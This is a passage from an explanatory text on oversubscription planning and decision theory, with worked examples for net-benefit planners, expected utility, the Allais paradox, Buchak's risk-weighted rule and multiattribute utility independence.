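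Benton and colleagues' planner, SapaPS, searches forward from the starting state and estimates at each state how much more net benefit is available. In their example, a truck carries three packages, and four towns each want one. Deliveries to towns 1, 2, 3 and 4 are worth 50, 100, 300 and 100. The best plan is to drive from the depot to town 2 at a cost of 90, then to town 3 at a cost of 200, then to town 4 at a cost of 50. The deliveries are worth 500 and the driving costs 340, so the net benefit is 160.

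To make its estimate, SapaPS ignores everything that actions undo or use up. When the truck drives to town 1, the simplified problem treats it as still being at the depot too, and the packages never run out. This makes it easy to find a plan for all four deliveries:

- depot to town 1, for 40
- depot to town 2, for 90
- town 2 to town 3, for 200
- depot to town 4, for 120.

SapaPS then removes goals that cost more than they are worth. The drive to town 4 costs 120 and only helps with a delivery worth 100, so SapaPS removes both. The drive to town 2 helps with two deliveries, because the route to town 3 starts there. The remaining deliveries are worth 450 and the remaining drives cost 330, so the estimated net benefit is 120.

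This is 40 below the true figure, because the simplified plan reaches town 4 from the depot instead of by the cheap road from town 3. If an estimate is too low, the program may discard a state that leads to the best plan. SapaPS doubles the estimate when it decides what to discard, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

Since every goal is optional, any sequence of actions that the search reaches is a valid plan, including doing nothing. The program can therefore keep the best plan found so far and return it whenever time runs out.

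A version called YochanPS entered the 2006 competition and won an award for distinguished performance. It solved 13 of 20 trucking problems, while the winner, SGPlan, solved all 20 and two other planners solved 3 and 4. It solved only 4 of 30 problems about chemical pathways, largely because it ran out of memory, while SGPlan solved all 30.

### Turning optional goals into compulsory ones

Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed that net-benefit problems don't need special planners at all. Their method translates each problem into an ordinary one, in which the planner has to achieve every goal at the lowest cost. For each optional goal *g*, the translation adds a compulsory goal that means "*g* has been dealt with". There are two ways to achieve it:

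- *collect*, which costs nothing but requires *g* to be true
- *forgo*, which costs *u*(*g*) and requires *g* to be false.

Both become available only after an action called *end*, which rules out any further ordinary actions. A planner therefore can't skip a goal without paying for it. The cost of a translated plan is

*c*(*π*) + Σ *u*(*g*) over missed goals = Σ *u*(*g*) over all goals − net benefit of *π*.

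The sum of the utilities of all goals is the same for every plan, so the translated plan with the lowest total cost has the highest net benefit. For the rover with a shared journey and energy priced at 1, a plan for A and B costs 9 plus a penalty of 6 for skipping C, for a total of 15. A plan for all three goals is better because it costs 14 and has no penalties. Because each penalty is finite, skipping a goal is always better when achieving it would add more to the plan's cost than the penalty.

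The order of the *collect* and *forgo* actions does not affect the result, so with ten optional goals, the same plan would appear in more than 3.6 million versions. Keyder and Geffner avoided this duplication by making the planner handle the goals in a fixed order.

They tested the translation on 180 problems from the 2008 planning competition. The best planner designed for optional goals had found optimal plans for 71 of them, while a version of the ordinary planner HSP solved 78 of the translated problems. In a second test, planners had to find good plans without proving them optimal. The ordinary planner LAMA found the best plan for 97 of 110 problems, while the most successful specialized planner did so for 34. The planner MIPS-XXL did worse with the translation, solving 50 of the 180 translated problems compared with 55 of the originals.

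Benton and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about an earlier version of the translation. Their planner found better plans when it treated goals as optional than when it worked on translated problems. On some of the harder rover problems, it responded to the translated version with a plan that did nothing and incurred every penalty, then failed to improve on that plan. Keyder and Geffner blamed a poor cost estimate that favoured skipping every goal, and the lack of a fixed order for the new actions. Their results support this explanation, since LAMA did very well on translated problems while YochanPS found the best plan for only 7 of the 110. The translation preserves the optimal plans, but how quickly a planner finds them depends on how it searches.

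### Searching within a fixed budget

Domshlak and Mirkis (2015), in *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, explain that maximizing net benefit means finding one shortest path through a graph of possible states, with the penalties as its last step. With a budget, a program instead has to find the path that uses the fewest resources to reach each state with some value, rule out the states beyond the budget, and pick the most valuable of the rest. Alternatively, it could record the remaining energy as part of each state, but for a rover with 10 units, that would create up to 11 copies of every state. *Oversubscription Planning* (Aghighi and Jonsson, 2014) describes a different, efficient way to turn oversubscription problems into ordinary ones.

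Domshlak and Mirkis kept the budget and used upper bounds on utility to narrow the search. For each state, their program estimates the most utility still reachable with the remaining budget, such as the rover's energy. If the estimate is no higher than the utility of the best plan so far, the program drops the state. As far as they knew, it was the first general-purpose program to solve oversubscription problems optimally.

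More recent work deals with budgets that shrink after planning. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, start from a checked plan that achieves every goal. Their program may delete steps but not add or reorder them. This suits space missions, where operators may prefer to skip some commands rather than upload an unchecked new sequence. Even this restricted problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

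Del Toro and colleagues compared two exact methods on 266 plans, with goals worth from 1 to 10 and budgets of 25, 50 and 75 percent of each plan's original cost. Sym-Osp, a leading optimal planner for oversubscription problems, solved 169, 156 and 154 plans at those respective budgets, within half an hour each. It did worse with larger budgets, probably because more combinations of steps fit. Integer programming, which describes the problem with yes-or-no variables and linear constraints, solved all 266 at every budget, including plans of up to 3,537 steps.

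Deleting steps from a plan can't produce a new route. If a rover's approved plan passes site B on the way to site A, dropping B saves only the work done at B, while a new plan might take a shorter route to A.

Other researchers want planners to explain which goals conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses two kinds of set for this. A minimal unsolvable subset is a group of goals that can't all be achieved, but can be if any one of them is dropped. A minimal correction set is a group of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no unnecessary removals.

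For the rover with separate trips, the minimal unsolvable subsets are {A, B} and {A, C}, so the correction sets are {A} and {B, C}. Giving up A loses 10 units of utility, while giving up B and C loses 13, so the rover should give up A. If A and B share a journey, only A and C conflict, and the rover should give up C, which loses 6.

Without utilities, a planner can still look for the largest set of goals it can achieve. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) proposes doing this by asking a series of questions about the possible plans. But the largest set may not be the most valuable. If A were worth 14 and each trip were separate, the rover would do better to achieve A alone than both B and C.

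## Weighing the chance of success against the importance of a goal

Planners for oversubscription problems usually assume that every action works as expected. In practice, a road may flood or an instrument may fail, so an agent choosing between goals has to consider both how likely it is to achieve each one and how much each one matters.

### Multiplying the chance by the utility

Suppose the dispatcher's truck has time for only one trip, either to take medicine to the clinic or to take food to the school. If the trip fails, the truck returns with nothing delivered, which has a utility of 0. Write *p*(A) for the chance of achieving goal A, and *u*(A) for the utility of achieving A alone. The expected utility of trying for A is

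*p*(A) *u*(A) + (1 − *p*(A)) × 0 = *p*(A) *u*(A),

so the agent should try for A rather than B when *p*(A) *u*(A) > *p*(B) *u*(B). Dividing both sides gives the same rule as a threshold:

*p*(A) / *p*(B) > *u*(B) / *u*(A).

The medicine alone has a utility of 0.7 and the food alone has 0.3. If the medicine has a 50 percent chance of getting through and the food has a 90 percent chance, their expected utilities are 0.35 and 0.27, so the truck should carry the medicine. The medicine is the better choice as long as its chance is more than about 43 percent (0.3/0.7) of the food's chance. It therefore needs a chance of more than about 39 percent if the food's chance is 90 percent, and more than about 43 percent if the food is certain to arrive.

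The medicine will fail to arrive half the time, but this doesn't make it the wrong choice. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is crushed by a cargo door that fell off an airliner. Crossing was still rational, because the rationality of an action depends on its expected result, given what the agent knows, and not on its actual result.

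The short form of the rule only works if failure has a utility of 0. On the equivalent scale with 5 for "neither", 8 for "food only" and 12 for "medicine only", it gives the medicine 50 percent of 12, which is 6, and the food 90 percent of 8, which is 7.2, so the food wrongly comes out ahead. The short form leaves out the 5 that each trip is worth when it fails. Including that value gives 8.5 for the medicine and 7.7 for the food, so the medicine is better, as before.

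### When failure makes things worse

Now suppose the road to the clinic is so bad that a failed medicine run wrecks the truck, and that the dispatcher gives this outcome a utility of −0.2. A failed food run still costs nothing. The medicine run is now worth

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.25,

which is less than 0.27, so the dispatcher should send the food. The medicine is just as likely to arrive as before, and its arrival is just as good.

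Importance is therefore not a fixed label on a goal. It is the difference between the outcome if the agent succeeds and the outcome if the agent fails. In general, the expected utility of an attempt is

*u*(failure) + *p* × [*u*(success) − *u*(failure)].

For the medicine run, the difference in brackets has grown from 0.7 to 0.9 because success now also saves the truck, but the attempt starts from −0.2 instead of 0. The two trips no longer have the same result when they fail, so the dispatcher can't compare them just by multiplying each chance by its difference, which would give 0.45 for the medicine and 0.27 for the food. With the starting points included, the medicine run is the better choice only if its chance of success is above (0.27 + 0.2)/0.9, or 52 percent.

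The difference in utility between success and failure does determine how much improving the odds is worth. If a guide raised the medicine run's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the run's expected utility would rise by 0.07 when failure is harmless and by 0.09 when failure wrecks the truck. The same increase for the food run would add only 0.03. If failure wrecks the truck, sending a guide with the medicine would raise that trip's expected utility from 0.25 to 0.34 and make it the better trip again.

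The risk of a wreck also makes a third option worth considering, leaving the truck at the depot. This has a utility of 0, so a medicine run with less than a 22 percent chance of success is worse than not sending the truck. When failure was harmless, any chance of success made the run better than not sending it.

### The standard gamble

The dispatcher's utility of 0.7 for "medicine only" comes from a matching gamble between "both" and "neither". The usual way to find such a match is called the standard gamble. In *Rational Decisions*, a set of Berkeley lecture slides, Russell and Song describe it as adjusting the probability of the better result until the person is indifferent.

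An interviewer might first offer a 90 percent chance of "both", which the dispatcher prefers to the sure delivery of medicine, and then a 50 percent chance, which the dispatcher refuses. The interviewer keeps narrowing the range until the dispatcher is indifferent between the gamble and the sure delivery, at 70 percent.

A wreck is worse than "neither", so the dispatcher needs a different gamble to set its utility. The dispatcher compares a certain "neither" with a lottery between "both" and a wreck. If a wreck has a utility of −0.2, the dispatcher should be indifferent when the chance of "both" is one in six, since 1/6 × 1 − 5/6 × 0.2 = 0. That may seem too mild, because it means accepting a five-in-six chance of losing the truck. A dispatcher who would accept the lottery only at even odds or better should give the wreck a utility of −1. The medicine run would then be worth −0.15, less than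 staying at the depot.

A gamble can also show how a small everyday loss compares with a disaster. In an example on Russell and Song's slides, a person is indifferent between paying $50 and taking a one-in-a-million chance of instant death. If death has a utility of 0 and no change has a utility of 1, paying $50 has a utility of 0.999999. Nearly all ordinary outcomes have utilities very close to 1 on this scale, so people would have to distinguish between minute probabilities to assign them. Using less extreme outcomes as the endpoints makes these judgments easier.

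Estimates of chances and utilities will contain errors, and the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated. Russell and Song call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then average about 1.5. The agent loses nothing by choosing that option, since all ten are worth the same, but it will usually get less than it estimated.

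### Is the rule circular?

The standard gamble derives utilities from preferences between lotteries, and the rule then uses those utilities to recommend preferences between lotteries. This can seem circular. If the medicine has a utility of 0.7 only because the dispatcher is indifferent at 70 percent, that utility can't be the reason the dispatcher should be indifferent there.

People who see utility as a summary of preferences agree that it doesn't explain them, but they argue that the rule still constrains choices. The dispatcher's two judgments, one about the medicine and one about the food, determine the choice between a 50 percent chance of medicine and a 90 percent chance of food. If the dispatcher prefers the food trip even though a failed trip would do no harm in either case, that preference conflicts with the first two judgments, and anyone who accepts the axioms has to change at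 least one of the three.

Arbital's online reference article *Utility function* says that the theory does not require anyone to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and that an agent with this preference doesn't need to have any utilities in mind. Russell and Song give the example of a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe from a table of moves, without using utilities or probabilities.

Others hold that there are facts about how much better one outcome is than another, that these facts don't depend on anyone's choices, and that utility should measure them. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, distinguish two readings of the claim that a gamble is better if it has a higher expected value. It can be a substantive claim about amounts of value that exist independently, or it can define what "how much better" means.

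Whether utility summarizes preferences or measures something prior to them matters when someone is cautious. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between saving ten lives for sure and a fair coin flip that saves nine or eleven. A person who prefers to save ten for sure must have a utility function in which the eleventh life adds less than the tenth. If utility just summarizes preferences, there is nothing more to explain. But if every life has the same value, the utility function combines that value with an aversion to risk, and one can ask whether the aversion is justified. Treating utility as a measure of something prior to preferences avoids the circularity, but it requires an argument that people should maximize the average of that thing rather than, say, play it safe.

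### The Port-Royal Logic

The advice to weigh a good by its probability is older than the theory of utility. In their 1662 textbook *Logic*, now known as the Port-Royal Logic, Arnauld and Nicole criticize people who consider only the size of a possible benefit or harm. They mention a princess who had heard of people being killed by a falling roof and refused to enter any house until someone had inspected the roof. They write that to decide what to do, one must consider the good and the evil and "also the probability whether it may happen or no".

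They illustrate this with a game in which ten people each stake one crown and one of them wins everything. Each player can win nine crowns or lose one, but is nine times as likely to lose. The game is fair because the expected gain, 1/10 × 9, equals the expected loss, 9/10 × 1. Lotteries are unfair because the organizer usually keeps a tenth of the money. In the ten-player game, that would reduce the winner's gain to eight crowns, and each player would lose a tenth of a crown on average.

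Arnauld and Nicole apply the same reasoning to fear. They estimate that lightning kills at most one person in two million, and conclude that people are wrong to be terrified of thunder even though the harm would be very great. They also think it would be foolish to bet twenty sols, a small sum, against a kingdom if the gambler could win only when a child drawing letters at random from a printer's case produced the first twenty lines of the *Aeneid*. In this case, multiplying the kingdom's value by the chance of winning it supports their conclusion, because the chance is less than one in 10⁹⁰⁰ and no kingdom is worth enough to make up for that.

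Unlike later writers, they measured gains in money, not utility. They also made an exception for infinite goods, concluding that the smallest chance of salvation is worth more than all the happiness of this world.

### The Allais choices

Expected utility allows for ordinary caution about money. The Toronto lecture notes, *2534 Lecture 2*, suggest that many people would value a fair coin flip for $200,000 or nothing at only about $40,000, although it pays $100,000 on average. For them, the utility of $40,000 is halfway between the utilities of nothing and $200,000. But in 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices that no assignment of utilities can fit.

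Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version of them in *Prospect Theory* (1979), with imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds. Each option can be set out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 34 | Tickets 35 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| C | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Of 72 people, 82 percent chose B over A and 83 percent chose C over D. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, preferring B to A means that

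*u*(2,400) > 0.33 *u*(2,500) + 0.66 *u*(2,400),

and so 0.34 *u*(2,400) > 0.33 *u*(2,500). Preferring C to D means exactly the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) reported that later experiments had confirmed findings of this kind with real as well as hypothetical payoffs.

A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three possible responses to preferences that seem to violate expected utility theory: calling the preferences irrational, redescribing the outcomes, or rejecting the theory.

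The case for calling them irrational relies on the independence axiom and is easy to see in the table. The last 66 tickets pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they give no reason to prefer one option to the other in either pair. On the first 34 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The statistician Leonard Savage at first made the Allais choices, then changed his mind after laying them out as numbered tickets. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed suggests that the mismatch between the theory and people's actual choices may not matter if the theory is about how people ought to choose. But some people study the table and keep their preferences, which makes that reply less convincing.

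A defender of expected utility can also say that "0" describes different outcomes in different gambles. Drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain 2,400 may bring painful regret, while losing with option C may not, because winning was never likely. The Toronto notes mention regret as a possible explanation. If the outcomes differ, their utilities can differ too, and the contradiction disappears. But anyone could excuse almost any pattern of choice by describing the outcomes in more detail, and then the axioms would rule out nothing.

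### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Buchak thinks the Allais preferences can be rational and that the theory should change to allow them. According to Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, rational choice involves utilities, probabilities and also an attitude to risk. In her theory, a function *r* represents this attitude. It turns each probability into a weight, rising from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. The risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is

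Σ [*r*(chance of *x* or better) − *r*(chance of better than *x*)] × *u*(*x*),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *x*. An equivalent method is to start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add each step up to a better one, multiplied by *r* of the chance of getting at least that far. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out, the rule is the same as expected utility when *r*(*p*) = *p*. Setting *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives less weight to improvements that are unlikely, which makes the agent cautious, while *r*(*p*) = √*p* makes the agent seek risks.

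The Toronto notes give a version of the Allais choices with larger prizes. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Suppose the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and *r*(*p*) = *p*². The gamble in the first choice is then worth

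0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901,

which is slightly less than the 1 for a certain million. In the second choice, the chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The rule therefore favours the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second, as most people do. With the same utilities, expected utility favours the chance of $5 million both times, by 1.09 to 1 and by 0.20 to 0.11.

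The result depends on the functions chosen. If utility is proportional to money, *p*² gives the usual answer to Kahneman and Tversky's first choice but not to the second. Using *p*^1.3 instead gives the usual answer to both, although C beats D by only 0.2 percent.

The rule can also change which goal an agent should pursue. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and no penalty for failure, the 50 percent chance of delivering medicine is worth 0.5² × 0.7 = 0.175, and the 90 percent chance of delivering food is worth 0.9² × 0.3 = 0.243. A dispatcher this cautious should send the food, even though a successful delivery of medicine is still worth 0.7 and one of food only 0.3.

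One difficulty is that the rule's answer depends on how much of a person's life the outcomes include. Suppose the person facing the first choice also has an unrelated 50% chance of receiving an inheritance that would add 3 to their utility. When the outcomes include the inheritance, the certain million scores 1.75 and the gamble scores 1.79, so the rule now favours the gamble. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to decide whether to apply it to single choices or to everything that might happen in a life. Expected utility avoids this problem because the chance of an inheritance adds 1.5 to both options. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends the rule against criticism of how it handles the Allais preferences and Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

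### Tiny chances of enormous value

If an agent multiplies a goal's importance by its chance of success, and importance has no upper limit, a goal that is important enough can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is to succeed. Beckstead and Thomas introduce the problem with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

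If utility is proportional to years of happy life, every trade multiplies expected utility by 9.99, so the person should accept all of them. Buchak's rule doesn't prevent this. It raises the prize needed to justify a given risk, but with *r*(*p*) = *p*², each trade still multiplies the score by 9.98.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, meaning that however small the chance of winning, a large enough finite prize is better than any given sure gain. It may be timid, meaning that a slight fall in the chance of some prize can outweigh any increase in its size. Or it may violate transitivity, so that in a series of gambles, each is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. An expected utility theory is reckless if utility has no upper limit and timid if utility has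 one.

Someone who treats utility as a summary of preferences can answer the devil that a person who would stop trading at some point doesn't have unlimited utility for extra years. Similarly, Arbital argues that anyone who claims one gain has a million times the utility of another must be willing to give up the ordinary gain for a 1-in-999,999 chance of the huge one. If they are not, the claim is false. Treating utility this way explains how people avoid being reckless, but it doesn't settle whether limiting utility is reasonable.

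### The price of a limit

Suppose the utility of *x* more years of happy life is *x*/(*x* + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The person then accepts five trades and stops at 100,000 years, because the fifth ticket has an expected utility of 0.99402 and the sixth has 0.99392. Even if the sixth ticket offered unlimited years, its expected utility could not exceed 0.999⁶, which is just below that of the fifth.

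The same function leads to strange choices at ordinary probabilities, even though stopping there seems sensible. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options on a fair coin flip. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. With the function above, the extra years add only about a hundred-millionth to the utility of heads. If the extra second of misery subtracts more than that from the utility of tails, the first option has the higher expected utility.

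A limit on total value also makes choices depend on things the agent can't affect. If the universe's total value is already near the limit, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing to it. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that events in remote galaxies long ago could make such help trivial.

A utility function with an upper limit can still rank some long shots above near-certain benefits. In a utopia, for example, historians might be almost sure that the past was as good as the present but unable to rule out that earlier generations hid terrible suffering. If the past was good, total value is close to its maximum, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds very little. If the past was terrible, there is much more room for improvement. A project that helps only a few people, and only if the past was terrible, could therefore be better than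 one that almost certainly helps everyone.

Another approach is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But whether an outcome falls below the threshold depends on how finely one describes it. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years can be divided into many slightly different lives, each with a very small probability, and ignoring them all would make the chance worthless. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But if the threshold is 0.00001, a big enough prize with a probability of 0.000011 can still outweigh any sure gain, which hardly seems less reckless.

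### The price of having no limit

If utility has no upper limit, an agent can rank a gamble above every result it could have. The St Petersburg game pays 2 units of utility if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Someone who has played and won any amount would trade the winnings to play an identical game again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory leads to gambles like this, unless it violates an even more basic principle, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

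Reckless agents also tend to become obsessed with infinite rewards. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite number of years is better than any given sure gain, then the same chance of infinitely many years must be better too. Arnauld and Nicole's exception for salvation follows directly. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilization that is nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. It could build a finite utopia, but if it were reckless, it would probably devote almost all its resources to research into infinite value. It would continue even as the evidence against infinite value grew, unless it became completely certain that infinite value was impossible.

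A person who is unsure whether value has a limit may end up in the same position. Some philosophers think that people should treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, and maximize expected utility in both cases. Suppose each theory of value that a person takes seriously has its own utility function, and the person agrees with any ranking that all these theories share. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's own utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with a positive weight for each. If one of those functions has no upper limit, the sum has none either, however small that function's weight. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a possible objection to using expected utility for uncertainty about values. They mention the alternative of following only the theory that seems most likely to be true, which would keep a very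 improbable theory from dominating the choice.

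## When the value of one goal depends on another

A storm is coming, and the dispatcher has two plans for delivering the medicine and the food. Under plan X, the truck takes both loads along a road that has a 50 percent chance of staying open, so it delivers both or neither. Under plan Y, the truck waits until the storm has closed either the clinic's road or the school's, with equal probability, and then makes the delivery that is still possible. Each goal has a 50 percent chance of being achieved under either plan.

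Whether the dispatcher should care which plan the truck follows depends on how much one delivery is worth without the other:

| Medicine only | Food only | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The first row has the utilities used so far. They add up to 1, the utility of both deliveries, so the plans tie. The second row might apply if the clinic and the school serve the same children and the medicine works badly on an empty stomach. The third might apply if both loads are mostly the same emergency supplies and the two buildings are side by side, so they could share. In the last two cases, the dispatcher can't choose well by looking at each goal's chance of success separately.

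### Utility independence and additive independence

An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences over lotteries on it are the same whatever levels the others are fixed at. Keeney (1973), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, arrived at this condition by generalizing a narrower one about attitudes to risk. Utility independence extends preferential independence, which concerns only sure outcomes, to lotteries.

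Panchal's lecture slides, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, show how to test for utility independence, using a fire department example from a textbook by Keeney and Raiffa. Suppose the second ladder truck always takes 6 minutes to reach a fire. The analyst asks a fire chief what guaranteed response time for the first ladder truck would be just as good as a 50-50 chance of 1 minute or 5 minutes. The analyst then repeats the question with the second truck taking 8 minutes. If the chief's answer changes, the first truck's response time is not utility independent of the second's. If the answer stays the same, the condition has passed one test, but it must hold for every lottery over the first truck's response time and every fixed response time for the second.

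Health and money can easily fail this test. In *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, Abbas (2010) builds a utility function for an imaginary cancer patient. With the best possible quality of life, a fair coin flip that pays $1 million or nothing is worth $500,000 to the patient. With a quality of life of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same coin flip is worth only about $410,000. The patient prefers more money in both conditions, but is more cautious about gambling for it when quality of life is low.

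Goals that an outcome either meets or misses are simpler, because a lottery on one such goal is just a chance of meeting it. An agent that always prefers to meet the goal will prefer the larger chance, whatever happens to the other goals. Each goal is then utility independent of the rest, even in the second and third rows of the table.

Additive independence is a stronger condition, which only the first row satisfies. Under this condition, preferences depend only on each attribute's own probabilities, not on how the attributes occur together. The standard test is the choice between plans X and Y. If two goals are additively independent, the agent must be indifferent between a coin flip that achieves either both goals or neither and a coin flip that achieves either only the first or only the second.

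For attributes with more than two levels, the same kind of indifference has to hold for every pair of levels. But Haddawy and Hanks point out that one comparison can be enough if the attributes are utility independent of each other. In their example, a person compares two coin flips. One gives "poor and famous" or "rich and anonymous", and the other gives "poor and anonymous" or "rich and famous". If the person cares about both wealth and fame and is indifferent between the flips, then the two attributes are additively independent.

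### Three formulas

These conditions determine which formula can combine the utilities of separate attributes. Let *u*ᵢ be the utility of attribute *i* on a scale from 0 to 1. For a goal, *u*ᵢ is 1 if the goal is met and 0 if it is missed. Let *u* be the overall utility, also from 0 to 1, and let *k*ᵢ be the value of *u* when attribute *i* is at its best and all the others are at their worst. For a goal, *k*ᵢ is the overall utility of meeting that goal alone.

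The additive formula is

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + … + *k*ₙ*u*ₙ.

It is correct exactly when the attributes are additively independent. The multiplicative formula is

1 + *ku* = (1 + *kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *kk*₂*u*₂) … (1 + *kk*ₙ*u*ₙ),

where *k* is one further constant. This formula, or the additive one, applies when every set of attributes is utility independent of the remaining ones. If only each single attribute is utility independent of the rest, the function may need the multilinear formula, which has a separate term for every combination of attributes. For three attributes, it is

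*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *k*₃*u*₃ + *k*₁₂*u*₁*u*₂ + *k*₁₃*u*₁*u*₃ + *k*₂₃*u*₂*u*₃ + *k*₁₂₃*u*₁*u*₂*u*₃.

The multilinear formula can fit any utility function over goals that are either met or missed. It needs a constant for every combination of goals, or 1,023 constants for ten goals. The multiplicative formula needs only the ten values *k*ᵢ, because they determine *k*.

To find *k* for the third row of the table, set both goals as met. The overall utility is then 1, so

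1 + *k* = (1 + 0.8*k*)(1 + 0.6*k*) = 1 + 1.4*k* + 0.48*k*².

One solution is *k* = 0, but that would turn the formula into a simple sum and make both deliveries worth 1.4. The other is *k* = −0.4/0.48, or about −0.83. For the second row,

1 + *k* = (1 + 0.2*k*)(1 + 0.1*k*) = 1 + 0.3*k* + 0.02*k*²,

which gives *k* = 0.7/0.02 = 35.

*k* is hard to interpret by itself because it lies between −1 and 0 for one kind of dependence and has no upper limit for the other. The product *kk*₁*k*₂ is easier to interpret because it is the amount by which the utility of achieving both goals differs from the sum of their separate utilities. It is 0.7 in the second row and −0.4 in the third.

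If *k* is positive, the goals are complements, so meeting one makes the other more valuable. If *k* is negative, they are substitutes, so meeting one makes the other less valuable. Fire trucks are substitutes in Panchal's example. If the first ladder truck arrives at once, the fastest arrival of the second is worth 0.19 more than the slowest. If the first is as slow as possible, the difference is 0.34.

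With three or more goals, the single *k* in the multiplicative formula makes either every pair of goals complements or every pair substitutes. Suppose the dispatcher also has a second load of food, which is a substitute for the first, while the medicine and the first load are complements. No value of *k* can represent both relationships, so the dispatcher needs at least some of the extra constants in the multilinear formula.

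### Aversion to losing on everything at once

Someone who prefers plan Y to plan X would rather be sure of one success than risk missing both goals for a chance of meeting both. This preference is an example of multivariate risk aversion, which Richard (1975) defined in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*. He considered three types of utility function that can be built from a separate function for each attribute, including the additive form, and found that only the "negative multiplicative form" has this kind of risk aversion. A later paper, *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions*, extended his results to a much wider range of utility functions.

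Caution about each attribute is separate from caution about how their risks combine. A person with an additive utility function can dislike every gamble on money and every gamble on leisure, and still be indifferent between a gamble that brings good luck with both or neither and one that brings good luck with exactly one.

An agent may prefer Y for either of two reasons. The goals may serve the same purpose, as the two loads of emergency supplies do. Or the goals may be separate, but the agent is cautious about the overall result. Suppose someone hopes for a payment of $10,000 this year and another next year, and cares only about the total. Plan X is then a fair coin flip for $20,000 or nothing, and plan Y is a certain $10,000. A cautious person chooses Y, even though the second payment adds as many dollars as the first.

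Abbas gives the mathematics for a similar case. If *x* is this year's payment, *y* is next year's and *β* is the discount applied to next year's money, the value of the two payments is the sum *x* + *βy*. For a person with a constant aversion *γ* to risk in that total, the utility function is

*u*(*x*, *y*) = −e^(−*γ*(*x* + *βy*)) = −e^(−*γx*) × e^(−*γβy*).

The value function is a sum, but the utility function is a product, so using the sum to rank lotteries would ignore the person's caution. Asking about X and Y shows that the utilities cannot simply be added, but finding out why requires further questions.

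### Better on every goal but worse overall

When the value of one goal depends on another, a plan that gives every goal a better chance can still have lower expected utility. Suppose the road in plan X has only a 40 percent chance of staying open. Each goal then has a 40 percent chance under X and a 50 percent chance under plan Y. But if the deliveries are worth 0.2 and 0.1 separately and 1 together, X has an expected utility of 0.4 and Y still has only 0.15.

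*Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 1997) proves that if the utility function is additive, a plan at least as good as another on each attribute is also at least as good overall. The same holds for the multilinear formula if, within each plan, success on one attribute doesn't affect the chance of success on another. Plans X and Y violate that condition as strongly as possible, because in X one delivery succeeds only if the other does, and in Y only if the other fails.

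If the two deliveries succeeded independently, the plan with the higher chance of each delivery would also have the higher expected utility. A 50 percent chance of each would give 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.325, and a 40 percent chance of each would give 0.16 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.232. A planner can therefore compare plans one goal at a time, even when the goals are complements, if their successes are independent. But goals often depend on the same truck, road or battery, and then their successes are usually related.

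### Goals that belong together

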